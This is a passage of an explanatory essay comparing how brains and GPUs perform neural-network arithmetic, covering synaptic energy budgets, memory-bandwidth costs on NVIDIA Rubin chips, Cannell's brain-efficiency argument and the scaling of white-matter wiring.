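# Why brains and GPUs find different things expensive: coordination, wiring, bandwidth, weight reuse and fast memory

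## How a brain and a GPU carry out the same calculation

A neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number of its own. Brains run networks of roughly this kind in living tissue. Artificial networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images but also suit this arithmetic very well.

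A network's substrate is the physical material it runs on. A weight is the strength of one connection, and an activation is a unit's output at a given moment. Weights last, sometimes for years, while activations change with every input.

Most of the work in a network is a single operation, the multiplication of a vector by a matrix. Write the activations of the sending units as a list $x$, and the weights as a table $W$ with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. Receiving unit $i$ then gets

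$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose three senders have activations 2, 0 and 1, and one receiver has weights 0.5, 4 and −0.25 for them. The receiver gets 1 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.75. Networks then pass each sum through a nonlinear function, which takes little computation by comparison. With 10,000 senders and 10,000 receivers, a more realistic size, $W$ has 100 million entries. We can follow the product of $W$ and the activations at this size through a brain and a GPU.

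### In tissue

A neuron is a cell with branching input fibres, called dendrites, and one branching output fibre, called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. Spikes from one cell are all nearly the same size, so the cell has to represent a larger activation by firing more often or through the timing of its spikes. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much the timing matters, but for the matrix product it is enough to treat $x_j$ as a firing rate.

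The spike travels down the axon and into every branch. A branch meets another cell at a synapse, which is usually a narrow gap. The spike lets calcium into the axon's ending, the calcium triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, and the transmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, so a small current flows there. A strong synapse releases more transmitter, or has more receptors for it, so the same spike produces a bigger current, and this is how the synapse multiplies the input by a weight. The weight is a physical property of the synapse, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory.

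A neuron needs no separate step to add its inputs, because currents from thousands of synapses combine as they flow along the dendrites to the cell body. Inhibitory synapses reduce the total. The voltage leaks away over about ten milliseconds, so the sum covers only recent inputs. If the voltage crosses the threshold, the cell fires, which sends $y_i$ to the next set of cells. Each column of $W$ corresponds to one sending cell's axon, and each row to one receiving cell's dendrites.

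Biological neurons match the formula only loosely. Synapses often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. A cell's outgoing synapses nearly all excite or nearly all inhibit, so the weights in a column of $W$ nearly all have the same sign, a restriction that artificial networks don't have. Dendrites also combine their inputs nonlinearly instead of just adding them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes copying this behaviour into artificial networks because it might reduce communication between units.

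*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 92,000 neurons and close to a billion synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. By either count, the 10,000-by-10,000 product needs about a tenth of a cubic millimetre of tissue. This compares only volume, because real cortex does not connect every cell in such a block to every other. One pass takes on the order of ten milliseconds.

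Most of the 100 million synapses would do nothing in that time. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* compiles mean firing rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, mostly from animals. At 4 per second, about 400 of the 10,000 sending neurons fire in any ten milliseconds, and the synapses of the other 9,600 use only the energy needed to maintain them.

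The brain uses most of its energy for signalling, though estimates differ on which part of signalling uses the most. An early budget for rat cortex, which *Synapses* recounts, attributed 47% to spikes and 34% to the currents in receiving cells. Later work lowered the figure for spikes because the early budget had extrapolated from squid axons, which waste more energy per spike than the insulated axons of vertebrates. *Energetic Constraints* gives rodent figures of around 20% for spikes and 50% for effects in the receiving cell.

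### On a GPU

On a GPU, $W$ is a block of numbers stored some distance from the circuits that do the multiplication. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes its current GPU, Rubin, as two pieces of silicon in one package with 224 processors called streaming multiprocessors. Together these contain 896 tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add small matrices. A model's weights normally sit in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the silicon. The silicon itself holds SRAM, a much smaller and faster memory, partly in a cache that the whole chip shares and partly inside each multiprocessor. The registers are closest to the arithmetic circuits and hold only the numbers in immediate use.

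The product then goes like this:

1. Software starts a kernel, a small program that all the multiprocessors run, each on its own part of the job. Here each one might take a band of rows of $W$.
2. A copying unit moves a block of $W$ from HBM into the multiprocessor's SRAM, along with the matching stretch of $x$.
3. The tensor cores multiply the block by the stretch of $x$ and add the results to running totals. Thousands of arithmetic units execute the same instruction at the same moment on different numbers.
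4. The kernel moves along the rows to the next block and repeats until it has covered their full length. Rubin's tensor cores take in twice as much of a row at once as those of the previous generation, Blackwell, so a product that took four rounds now takes two.
5. The kernel writes $y$ to memory, and the next kernel reads it back as its own $x$.

The handover between kernels in the last step can leave parts of the GPU idle. Some of one kernel's blocks may finish early while the next kernel still has to wait for the rest. Rubin has new hardware support for starting the next kernel sooner. When a model is too large for one chip, software splits it across several, and activations also have to cross the links between them.

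Rubin's fastest arithmetic uses four-bit numbers, so the 100 million weights in $W$ take up 50 megabytes, ignoring some small scaling factors. NVIDIA's product page lists a memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between HBM and the processor, of 19.2 terabytes per second. Fetching $W$ therefore takes at least 2.6 microseconds. The 200 million multiplications and additions take about 6 nanoseconds at the listed peak of 35 quadrillion per second, so the tensor cores would be idle more than 99% of the time. Real kernels reach neither peak, but the gap between the two times is far too wide for that to matter much. NVIDIA calls the phase in which a language model generates text "fundamentally memory subsystem bound".

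Even with its tensor cores mostly unused, a GPU finishes the calculation thousands of times faster than brain tissue. But it has to process a network's matrices one after another, while every synapse in a brain is available all the time.

### What counts as a cost

Cost here means the energy an operation uses, the time it takes, the space it occupies, and the capacity it leaves idle. Idle capacity counts because someone had to build the unused tensor cores in the example and has to keep them powered, and an animal has to feed neurons that are not firing.

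The matrix product itself needs one multiplication for each nonzero weight paired with a nonzero activation, a sum for each row, and some way for each $x_j$ to reach the rows that use it. The formula doesn't require weights to move, but moving them is most of the work on a GPU. It can also use most of the energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times the energy of adding them.

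The formula also has no term for distance. Reordering the receiving units doesn't change the mathematics or the time a GPU takes, because the GPU still handles a table of the same size. In tissue, the same reordering would mean moving cells or growing longer axons.

Brains and GPUs also handle zeros differently. The second sender in the small example had an activation of 0, so its weight of 4 contributed nothing. In a brain, that sender would be a silent cell and cause no current. A GPU computing an ordinary dense product still fetches the 4 and multiplies it by 0. Rubin can skip some zeros when they fall in a regular pattern, which is why NVIDIA advertises 50 quadrillion operations per second for running models. The 35 quadrillion figure is for dense calculations, which skip no zeros.

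### Reference figures

The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the popular figure of 86 billion suggests. That figure comes from four male brains, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that a sample of four supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. The same reasoning applied to a second study, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for why the two ranges barely overlap.

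Synapse totals are also uncertain because they are calculated from neuron counts. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* calculates a total of 150 trillion from about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron, which requires about 21 billion neurons in the cortex. That is the highest of the three study averages in *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The lowest, 10.2 billion, would give a total of about 70 trillion synapses. For the brain's power use, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* uses the commonly cited 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts.

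The GPU figures changed because NVIDIA revised them. It announced Rubin with 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and links of 3.6 terabytes per second, then lowered both in its published specifications, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The version for eight-GPU servers was cut further, to 130 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth across all eight chips, or about 16 each, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

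The GPU's power draw is the least settled figure. In a June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one four-GPU system, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts. NVIDIA also plans on 40,000 of the chips in a 100-megawatt facility, or 2,500 watts per chip including a share of the power for everything else in the building.

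| Quantity | Figure | Range or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human brain** | | | |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 61 to 99 billion | Goriely |
| Synapses in the cortex | 150 trillion | about 70 to 150 trillion, depending on the neuron count | *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*; *The uniqueness of the human brain* |
| Mean firing rate | 1.5 to 4 per second | 0.15 to 16 across neurons; largely animal data | *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* |
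| Conduction speed of axons | 1 to 10 metres per second for many axons in the brain | below 1 in the thinnest fibres, about 100 in the thickest insulated ones | rough textbook values |
| Power | 20 watts | 15 to 25 watts | *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* |
| **One Rubin GPU** | | | |
| HBM capacity | 288 gigabytes | in the 72-GPU rack | NVIDIA |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 terabytes per second | 22 as announced; about 16 in eight-GPU servers | NVIDIA; PCWPlus |
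| Dense 4-bit training arithmetic | 35 quadrillion operations per second | 17.5 at 8 bits, 4 at 16 bits | NVIDIA |
| Links to other GPUs | 3 terabytes per second | 3.6 as announced; both directions together | NVIDIA; NVIDIA |
| Power | 1,800 watts | up to 2,300 for the chip (unofficial); 2,500 with its share of the facility | NVIDIA; Tom's Hardware |

As a rough estimate from the table, if 150 trillion synapses each receive 1.5 to 4 spikes a second, the cortex handles 225 to 600 trillion synaptic events per second. One Rubin can do about 17 quadrillion multiply-and-add pairs per second, at least 29 times as many. But storing a single 4-bit number for each synapse would take 75 terabytes, the memory of about 260 Rubins.

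The first half of that comparison is uncertain because it counts a synaptic event as one multiplication. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* reports estimates of the brain's computing power from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. *Physical principles* cites a definition that gives at least 10¹⁷, with a warning not to take the analogy literally. Whether one chip does more calculations per second than a brain therefore depends on what counts as an operation. The chip's shortage of memory depends less on definitions, though it may not hold if most synapses turn out to be redundant.

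A brain has to run on very little power, fit inside a skull, learn from experiences one at a time as they happen, and arrange its circuits roughly as a sheet. A GPU is free of most of these constraints, but it is efficient only at dense operations in which many units do the same thing at once, and it can multiply numbers far faster than it can fetch them. How many of the differences in architecture and learning between brains and artificial networks follow from these constraints?

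## The energy cost of moving information

Multiplying an activation by a weight takes little energy in a brain or on a GPU, and usually less than bringing the two together. A brain moves only activations, because each weight stays in its synapse. A GPU must also move weights, and a large network has thousands of times more weights than activations.

Measurements easily show that moving information on a GPU takes a lot of energy, but how much it takes in a brain depends on which biological processes we count as moving information and which as computing with it.

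### Where the brain's energy goes

Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which the brain makes almost entirely from glucose. Neurons use most of their ATP to pump ions. Spikes and excitatory synaptic currents let sodium into the cell, and pumps in the membrane push it back out, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions. Researchers can therefore estimate how much energy each stage of signalling uses by working out how much sodium it lets in.

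*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) produced the early rodent budget from the previous section, in which spikes used the most energy. It attributed 13% of signalling energy to the resting potential, the voltage that even a silent neuron has to maintain across its membrane. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) redid the calculation after experiments showed that a spike in a cortical neuron lets in only 24% more sodium than the theoretical minimum. The original budget had assumed four times the minimum. After the correction, currents in receiving cells used the most energy, and the resting potential's share rose to 20%.

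These budgets come out lower than measured energy use. Howarth and colleagues estimate a total of 27 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute, including an allowance for the cell's general upkeep, while measurements in rats give 33 to 50. They think uncertainty about upkeep is the most likely reason. The budgets may also underestimate the energy used to recycle vesicles, the small packets that release transmitter at a synapse, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*.

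Human neurons are larger than rodent ones, so each spike uses more energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled up the rodent figures for a human cortical neuron with 17,500 synapses and 100 millimetres of axon inside the cortex. By this estimate, one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. The currents the spike causes in other cells account for 52% of this, and sending it along the axon accounts for 33%.

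Lennie then used the human cortex's glucose consumption to estimate how often its neurons can fire. Maintaining the resting potentials of neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells, takes 38% of the energy, and nearly half goes to work unrelated to signalling. That leaves about 13% for spikes, enough for each neuron to fire 0.16 times per second. If a strong signal means ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. Lennie's estimate predates the finding that spikes use less energy than the 2001 budget assumed, so the real rate is probably higher. *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate at about 1.2 per second for the awake human cortex, a quarter of the rate in rats. Both human estimates are below the largely animal-based range of 1.5 to 4 in the reference table.

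Yu and colleagues also made a separate energy budget for white matter, the bundles of mostly insulated axons that connect distant regions. *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), attributes 70% of the energy used in grey matter to signalling, but only 18% in white matter, where resting potentials take 58%. So a long-distance axon uses energy mainly to maintain itself and stay ready to carry spikes, whether or not it carries many. This fits the review's finding that working on a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest.

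### How much of it is communication?

In a 2020 draft of *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert estimated that long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. The published version of 2021 lowered the figure for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. These are watts of ATP used in the cortex, so they don't have to add up to the 20 watts of glucose that the whole brain consumes.

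The ratio is so high partly because Levy and Calvert define computation narrowly. They treat a neuron as estimating some hidden feature of its inputs, then expressing the estimate in the interval between two spikes. *Brain power*, a commentary by Balasubramanian (2021), gives the example of a cell in visual cortex that signals a horizontal bar. Levy and Calvert count as computation only the energy the cell needs to pump ions back after the excitatory currents that lead up to a spike. They count spikes, vesicle recycling and the resting potential of axons as communication. They also assign 27% of the cortex's power to growing and building synapses, which is arguably energy used for learning.

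This boundary is hard to apply consistently. Balasubramanian cites Attwell and Laughlin's finding that spikes and their effects on receiving cells dominate the brain's energy use, and describes these processes as communication. But Levy and Calvert count the excitatory currents in receiving cells as computation.

By Lennie's figures, computation (the currents in receiving cells) uses about 7% of the cortex's energy, and communication (sending spikes along axons, and releasing and recycling transmitter) uses about 6%. But Lennie assumes that the energy needed to maintain a resting potential grows with the cell's surface area, and about three quarters of a cortical neuron's surface is axon. If we add the axons' share of resting potentials, communication rises to about 27% of the cortex's energy, about four times as much as computation.

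Including resting potentials seems reasonable, because an axon can't carry a spike unless the cell keeps it charged. Counting white matter, which only carries spikes, would raise the ratio further. So the brain probably uses more energy moving information than computing with it, but a factor of 35 is much less certain than a factor of a few.

### Energy per operation on a chip

Engineers measure these amounts of energy in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) reports power measurements for an H100, an NVIDIA GPU two generations older than Rubin. When the chip used each weight many times, a 16-bit operation took about 1 pJ, including the chip's other energy use. When it used each weight only a few times, each operation took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

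| Operation | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers, arithmetic circuit only | 0.02 pJ | Dally, in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100, whole chip, high reuse | about 1 pJ | Adiletta and colleagues |
| One 4-bit operation on a Rubin, whole chip, at its listed peak | about 0.05 pJ | 1,800 watts divided by 35 quadrillion operations per second |
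| Move one bit one millimetre across a chip | 0.2 pJ | Adiletta and colleagues |
| Read a 32-bit number from a small SRAM beside the arithmetic | about 5 pJ | rough engineering value |
| Read a 32-bit number from a larger SRAM elsewhere on the chip | about 50 pJ | rough engineering value |
| Read one bit from HBM3e, the generation of HBM before Rubin's | 3.44 pJ | a reported figure that Adiletta and colleagues use to check their own model |
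| Fetch two 32-bit numbers from memory outside the chip | 1,300 pJ | Dally, in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* |

William Dally is NVIDIA's chief scientist. The 64,000-fold ratio between the energy of fetching and adding comes from the first and last rows. That ratio is close to a worst case, because it compares addition, which uses less energy than multiplication, with fetching from a memory that needs about 20 pJ per bit. At 3.44 pJ per bit, fetching the same two numbers takes 220 pJ, or 11,000 times the energy of adding them.

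Most of the energy difference between SRAM and HBM comes from distance. At 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre, moving a 32-bit number eight millimetres across a chip takes about 50 pJ. Wires inside the memory use energy too. Adiletta and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving data within the HBM stack took 74% of its energy, while the interface to the processor took 14%. They propose a smaller stack with shorter internal wires, which in their model needs only 1.45 pJ per bit.

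Fetching a 16-bit weight from HBM3e takes 55 pJ, and the multiplication and addition that use it together take about 2 pJ. The GPU therefore has to use each fetched weight roughly 28 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch.

The 10,000-by-10,000 matrix from the previous section has 100 million 4-bit weights, which occupy 400 million bits. Fetching them once takes 1.4 millijoules at the HBM3e figure, while the arithmetic takes about 10 microjoules at Rubin's listed peak. Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, or about 9 watts. Averaged over 21 billion neurons, that is about 0.04 microjoules for 10,000 neurons over ten milliseconds, including all their upkeep.

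The GPU needs over 30,000 times as much energy as the tissue if it fetches the matrix for a single input. If it could share the fetch among unlimited inputs, it would still need about 250 times as much. Most of this gap comes from silent neurons. At 1.2 spikes per second, only about one synapse in 80 receives a spike in ten milliseconds, while the GPU multiplies by every weight. The tissue uses between 0.03 and 0.04 pJ per synapse that receives a spike, about a third of the 0.1 pJ that Rubin uses at its peak for a 4-bit multiplication and addition. The GPU's higher energy use therefore comes mainly from fetching weights and multiplying them by zero inputs.

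### Moving the weights of a brain-sized network

Jacob Cannell worked out what fetching would cost at the scale of a whole brain. In a long post on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, takes a network with 10¹⁵ bits of weights and assumes that every bit travels three centimetres from memory to processor. A wire uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, so the energy for one step of the network is

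$$10^{15}\ \text{bits} \times 10^{-19}\ \frac{\text{J}}{\text{bit}\cdot\text{nm}} \times 3\times10^{7}\ \text{nm} = 3{,}000\ \text{J}$$

At 100 steps per second this comes to 300 kilowatts. The HBM3e figure, which doesn't depend on an assumed distance, gives nearly the same result. Moving 10¹⁵ bits at 3.44 pJ each takes 3,440 joules per step, or 344 kilowatts. The match is partly luck, since much of the real energy goes into wires inside the memory stack.

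A brain leaves the weights in place and sends only the neurons' outputs. There are around 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights, so Cannell estimates that this is about 10,000 times more efficient. At HBM3e's energy per bit, sending 10¹¹ bits takes 0.34 joules per step, or 34 watts at 100 steps per second.

The factor of 10,000 compares how many numbers are moved, so the energy ratio could be higher or lower. Each output has to reach thousands of synapses, which adds to the brain's energy use. Lennie's figure for the average axon is 10 centimetres of branches in the cortex alone, over three times Cannell's three centimetres. But a neuron that fires about once a second doesn't send a spike at each of 100 steps. Neither correction is nearly large enough to cancel the advantage of leaving the weights in place.

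Batching reduces the GPU's disadvantage. If many copies of the network run together on different inputs, the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, which divides the fetching energy among the copies. The arithmetic energy per copy stays the same, because each copy needs its own calculations. If the 10¹⁵ bits hold 4-bit weights, one step takes 500 trillion operations for each copy, or about 26 joules at Rubin's peak efficiency.

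| Copies sharing each fetch | Fetching, per copy | Arithmetic, per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 344 kilowatts | 2.6 kilowatts |
| 10 | 34 kilowatts | 2.6 kilowatts |
| 100 | 3.4 kilowatts | 2.6 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 0.34 kilowatts | 2.6 kilowatts |

Beyond about 130 copies, arithmetic uses more energy than fetching the weights. Cannell also considered a thousand copies, because a network of this size would need about a thousand GPUs from 2021 just to hold its weights, and those GPUs could do enough arithmetic to run a thousand copies. But sharing the fetch saves energy only when there are many inputs to process at once, because a single copy that has to finish one step before starting the next still uses all the energy of the fetch.

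### Is the brain near the limits of physics?

Cannell's post also makes a much broader claim, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limits on energy efficiency for a computer of its size. The argument begins with Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that used so little would make errors half the time, so Cannell allows 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per bit, depending on how reliable it has to be. One electronvolt is about 54 times the Landauer minimum.

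Cannell then treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses this much energy to pass on a bit. If each of the brain's wires carries 10 bits per second on average, together they need about 1 watt. A separate argument estimates that synapses add 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain, because a multiplication with 8-bit precision needs around 100,000 charge carriers to average out the noise. The brain's actual consumption is not far above these figures.

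The brain looks very inefficient when measured against the plain Landauer minimum. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts the energy needed to send one bit through a chemical synapse at about 100,000 $k_B T$. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 23 pJ for a spike, nearly 8 billion times the minimum for one bit. Levy and Calvert find a 10⁸-fold gap between a neuron's computation and the best possible. Cannell can fairly reply that no useful computer could run at the plain minimum, but then the claim depends on the added assumptions about wires and precision.

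The assumption about wires is the weaker one. Sending a bit down an ordinary wire means charging the wire, and the energy needed depends on the wire's shape, its insulation and the square of the voltage. Thermodynamics doesn't fix that energy at one electronvolt per nanometre. Cannell's figure for wires falls tenfold when the voltage drops from 1 volt to 0.1, with error correction to make up for lost reliability. Light and superconductors can carry signals with far less loss. Cannell excludes them as impractical over short distances, which may be right but is an engineering judgement.

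*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) goes further than Cannell and calculates that the brain is 79% as efficient as the Landauer limit allows, using 3 watts when the minimum is 2.37. The calculation, set out in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), is based on 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing 128 bits. The reference table implies at most 600 trillion synaptic events per second. If each erased 5 bits, the Landauer limit would be about 9 microwatts, and the brain's 3 watts would be over 300,000 times higher. The paper calls its estimate a rough reference, but the estimate depends so heavily on what counts as an operation that it is almost useless for judging efficiency.

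Other critics question whether energy efficiency matters as much as Cannell thinks. One reader commented on *Brain Efficiency* that birds fly further per calorie than planes, but planes have cheap fuel and arrive sooner. Another thought that $2,000 a year in energy for each human-level AI would be trivial. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2.9 kilowatts per copy in the last row of the table above would cost about $2,600 a year, far less than the hardware.

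The weight-moving calculation uses the measured energy of real memory, so it doesn't depend on the thermodynamic claim. The comparison of the matrix product in tissue and on a GPU doesn't either, but Cannell's forecasts from the brain's supposed efficiency do. If the brain were near the thermodynamic limit, AI of human ability would become possible only as conventional chips stopped improving, and would have little room to become more efficient afterwards. The brain's 20 watts show what one arrangement of memory and wiring can achieve, but without a good estimate of the limit, we can't rule out a computer that needs much less.

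## Connections as physical wires and as stored numbers

A brain can leave its weights in place because an axon already runs to every synapse. Building an axon takes energy, and the axon then takes up volume and needs energy for maintenance even when no spike travels along it. It also delays each signal by the time a spike takes to cross it. Volume, energy and delay all increase with the axon's length.

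A GPU stores the pattern of connections as data, without a separate wire for each one. On a single chip, every entry in the table $W$ takes the same memory and computation, whichever two units it joins. Distance matters again when a network is too large for one chip. According to NVIDIA's revised specifications, a Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, but its links to other GPUs carry only 3 terabytes per second in total, 1.5 in each direction.

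### Joining every neuron to every other

Suppose the human cortex has $N$ = 16 billion neurons, near the middle of the published averages, and each one connects to all the others. That would take about $N^2$, or 2.6 × 10²⁰, synapses. At one cubic micrometre each, the synapses alone would fill 256 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a 100-square-metre flat. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, measured the human cerebrum at only 905 cubic centimetres on average.

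The wires could take far more room than the synapses. Braitenberg (2001), in *Brain Size and Number of Neurons*, gave every connection its own fibre, with a cross-section $a$ and an average length of half the brain's width. If the brain is about as wide as the cube root of its volume, then

$$V = N^2 \cdot a \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}V^{1/3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \left(\frac{aN^2}{2}\right)^{3/2}$$

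Connecting each of 16 billion neurons directly to every other, using fibres with a cross-section of one square micrometre, would take a cube 11 kilometres wide. The volume grows with the cube of the number of neurons, because adding neurons adds fibres and makes every fibre longer.

Real axons branch, so thousands of synapses can share most of one wire. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Wen and Chklovskii (2005) found that with branching, the wires need only about as much room as the synapses. This shrinks the cube from 11 kilometres to around 6 metres. But thin, uninsulated fibres carry spikes at about a metre per second, so a signal would still need several seconds to cross it.

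A GPU couldn't hold this network either. Storing a 4-bit weight for every pair of neurons would take 128 exabytes, the memory of about 440 million Rubins. Doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the GPU memory needed, but the longest link would take no more resources to use, whereas in Braitenberg's brain it would multiply the volume by eight and double the distance every signal has to travel.

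Artificial networks avoid the full table by arranging units in layers and connecting each layer only to the next. Cortex has to be more selective. Wen and Chklovskii assume that neurons working closely together can tolerate delays of about a millisecond, and calculate that at most around 10,000 neurons can have all their axons and dendrites within reach of one another. That is roughly the number in a cortical column, a cylinder of tissue running through the thickness of the cortex. Even there, only 10 to 30% of the places where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse have one. So the 10,000-by-10,000 matrix that a GPU fetches in under three microseconds is about the largest that cortex could implement in full, and cortex makes only a minority of those connections.

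### Many short links and a few long ones

Larger networks of neurons need long axons, but they can manage with few of them. Wen and Chklovskii model a brain in which each neuron connects to its neighbours and sends a single long axon to some other place. Most long axons in large brains have an insulating sheath of myelin, and their conduction speed is proportional to their diameter $D$, at about 5 metres per second for each micrometre. If these axons take up most of the brain's volume, and their length $L$ is about the brain's width, then $L^3 \approx N L D^2$ and $L \approx D\sqrt{N}$. The delay is

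$$T = \frac{L}{B D} \approx \frac{\sqrt{N}}{B}$$

where $B$ is the 5 metres per second per micrometre. For 10 billion neurons, this comes to 20 milliseconds.

Axon diameter doesn't affect the delay, because thicker axons carry signals faster but enlarge the brain by just enough to cancel the gain. The same model gives a delay of 0.6 milliseconds for a mouse, compared with 50 milliseconds if every neuron in its cortex connected to every other. These estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

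The model also explains why brains keep their long axons in separate white matter instead of threading them through the grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and synapses. A long axon running through a local circuit pushes its neurons apart, so signals between them take longer. Thicker local wires can't make up the lost time, because the speed of uninsulated fibres grows only with about the square root of their diameter. Past a certain thickness, the extra distance adds more time than the extra speed saves. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that axons and dendrites make up about 60% of grey matter, the same share that one analysis found would minimise local delays.

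The real cortex has even fewer long axons than the model. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, estimated the number using diffusion MRI, a type of brain scan that follows the movement of water along fibres. The scans show which areas are connected and the relative strength of each connection, but not the number of axons. To convert strength into axon counts, Rosen and Halgren used the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, because anatomists have counted its axons under the microscope. One unit of connection strength in their scans corresponded to about two axons.

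By this method, 2.4 billion axons run between the 360 areas on a standard map of the cortex, enough for fewer than 22% of the cortex's pyramidal cells, its main excitatory neurons, to reach beyond their own area. About half of these axons connect adjacent areas. Two areas typically have about 6,200 axons between them if they are in the same hemisphere and about 1,300 if they are in opposite hemispheres. Connecting every neuron to every neuron in other areas would take about 10¹¹ times as many axons.

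Repeating the analysis with another group's processing of the scans gave only a third as many axons. The total can't be much higher than 2.4 billion, because that many axons of the assumed thickness would already fill 96% of the white matter. With 2.4 billion long axons instead of 10 billion, Wen and Chklovskii's formula gives a delay of about 10 milliseconds.

### White matter in larger brains

White matter tends to grow faster than grey matter as brains get larger. If the number of long axons is proportional to grey matter volume, and their length to its cube root, white matter volume should grow as grey matter volume to the power 4/3. Laughlin and Sejnowski report a measured exponent of 1.23 across 59 mammal species. They attribute the shortfall to the cortex getting slightly thicker in larger brains, so that its area grows more slowly than its volume. The number of long axons seems to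 increase in proportion to the area.

Later samples give lower exponents. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) reported 1.16 in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, and Ardesch and colleagues found 1.10 in 14 primate species.

| Basis | Exponent | Growth in white matter when grey matter grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Long axons in proportion to grey matter | 1.33 | 22 times |
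| 59 mammal species, Laughlin and Sejnowski | 1.23 | 17 times |
| 103 mammal species, Puxeddu and colleagues | 1.16 | 14 times |
| 14 primate species, Ardesch and colleagues | 1.10 | 13 times |

The confidence interval for primates is 0.99 to 1.21, so those data don't quite rule out white and grey matter growing in proportion. There may be no single law for all mammals. Ardesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which white matter did not grow faster than grey matter in hoofed animals, and *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that rodents and primates follow different rules. The usual derivation assumes that the same share of cortical neurons sends axons into the white matter in every species, which may not be true.

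At least in primates, larger brains have a smaller proportion of long connections. Ardesch and colleagues divided each brain's connections into ten bins by length, relative to the length of the brain. The two shortest bins held 36% of the connections in a galago, a primate with a cerebrum of under three cubic centimetres, and 60% in humans. The galago figure comes from a single brain, and diffusion MRI misses some connections and shows others that don't exist. But a simpler measurement that doesn't depend on tracing fibres shows the same trend. For each square centimetre of corpus callosum, a galago has 90 square centimetres of cortex and a human has 211.

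*Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* estimates how the length of connections between cortical areas scales with brain size. These connections become exponentially rarer with distance, and their typical length grows roughly as the 0.23 power of grey matter volume, while brain width grows as the 0.33 power. If grey matter grows a thousandfold, the brain becomes ten times as wide, but its typical connection becomes only about five times as long. The fit uses only three species, so extrapolating it to humans is shaky.

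### How close brains come to the shortest wiring

The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued in 1899 that the shapes of neurons follow from a law that conserves the volume of their wiring. Researchers can now test versions of this idea using connectomes, which are maps of individual neurons and their synapses.

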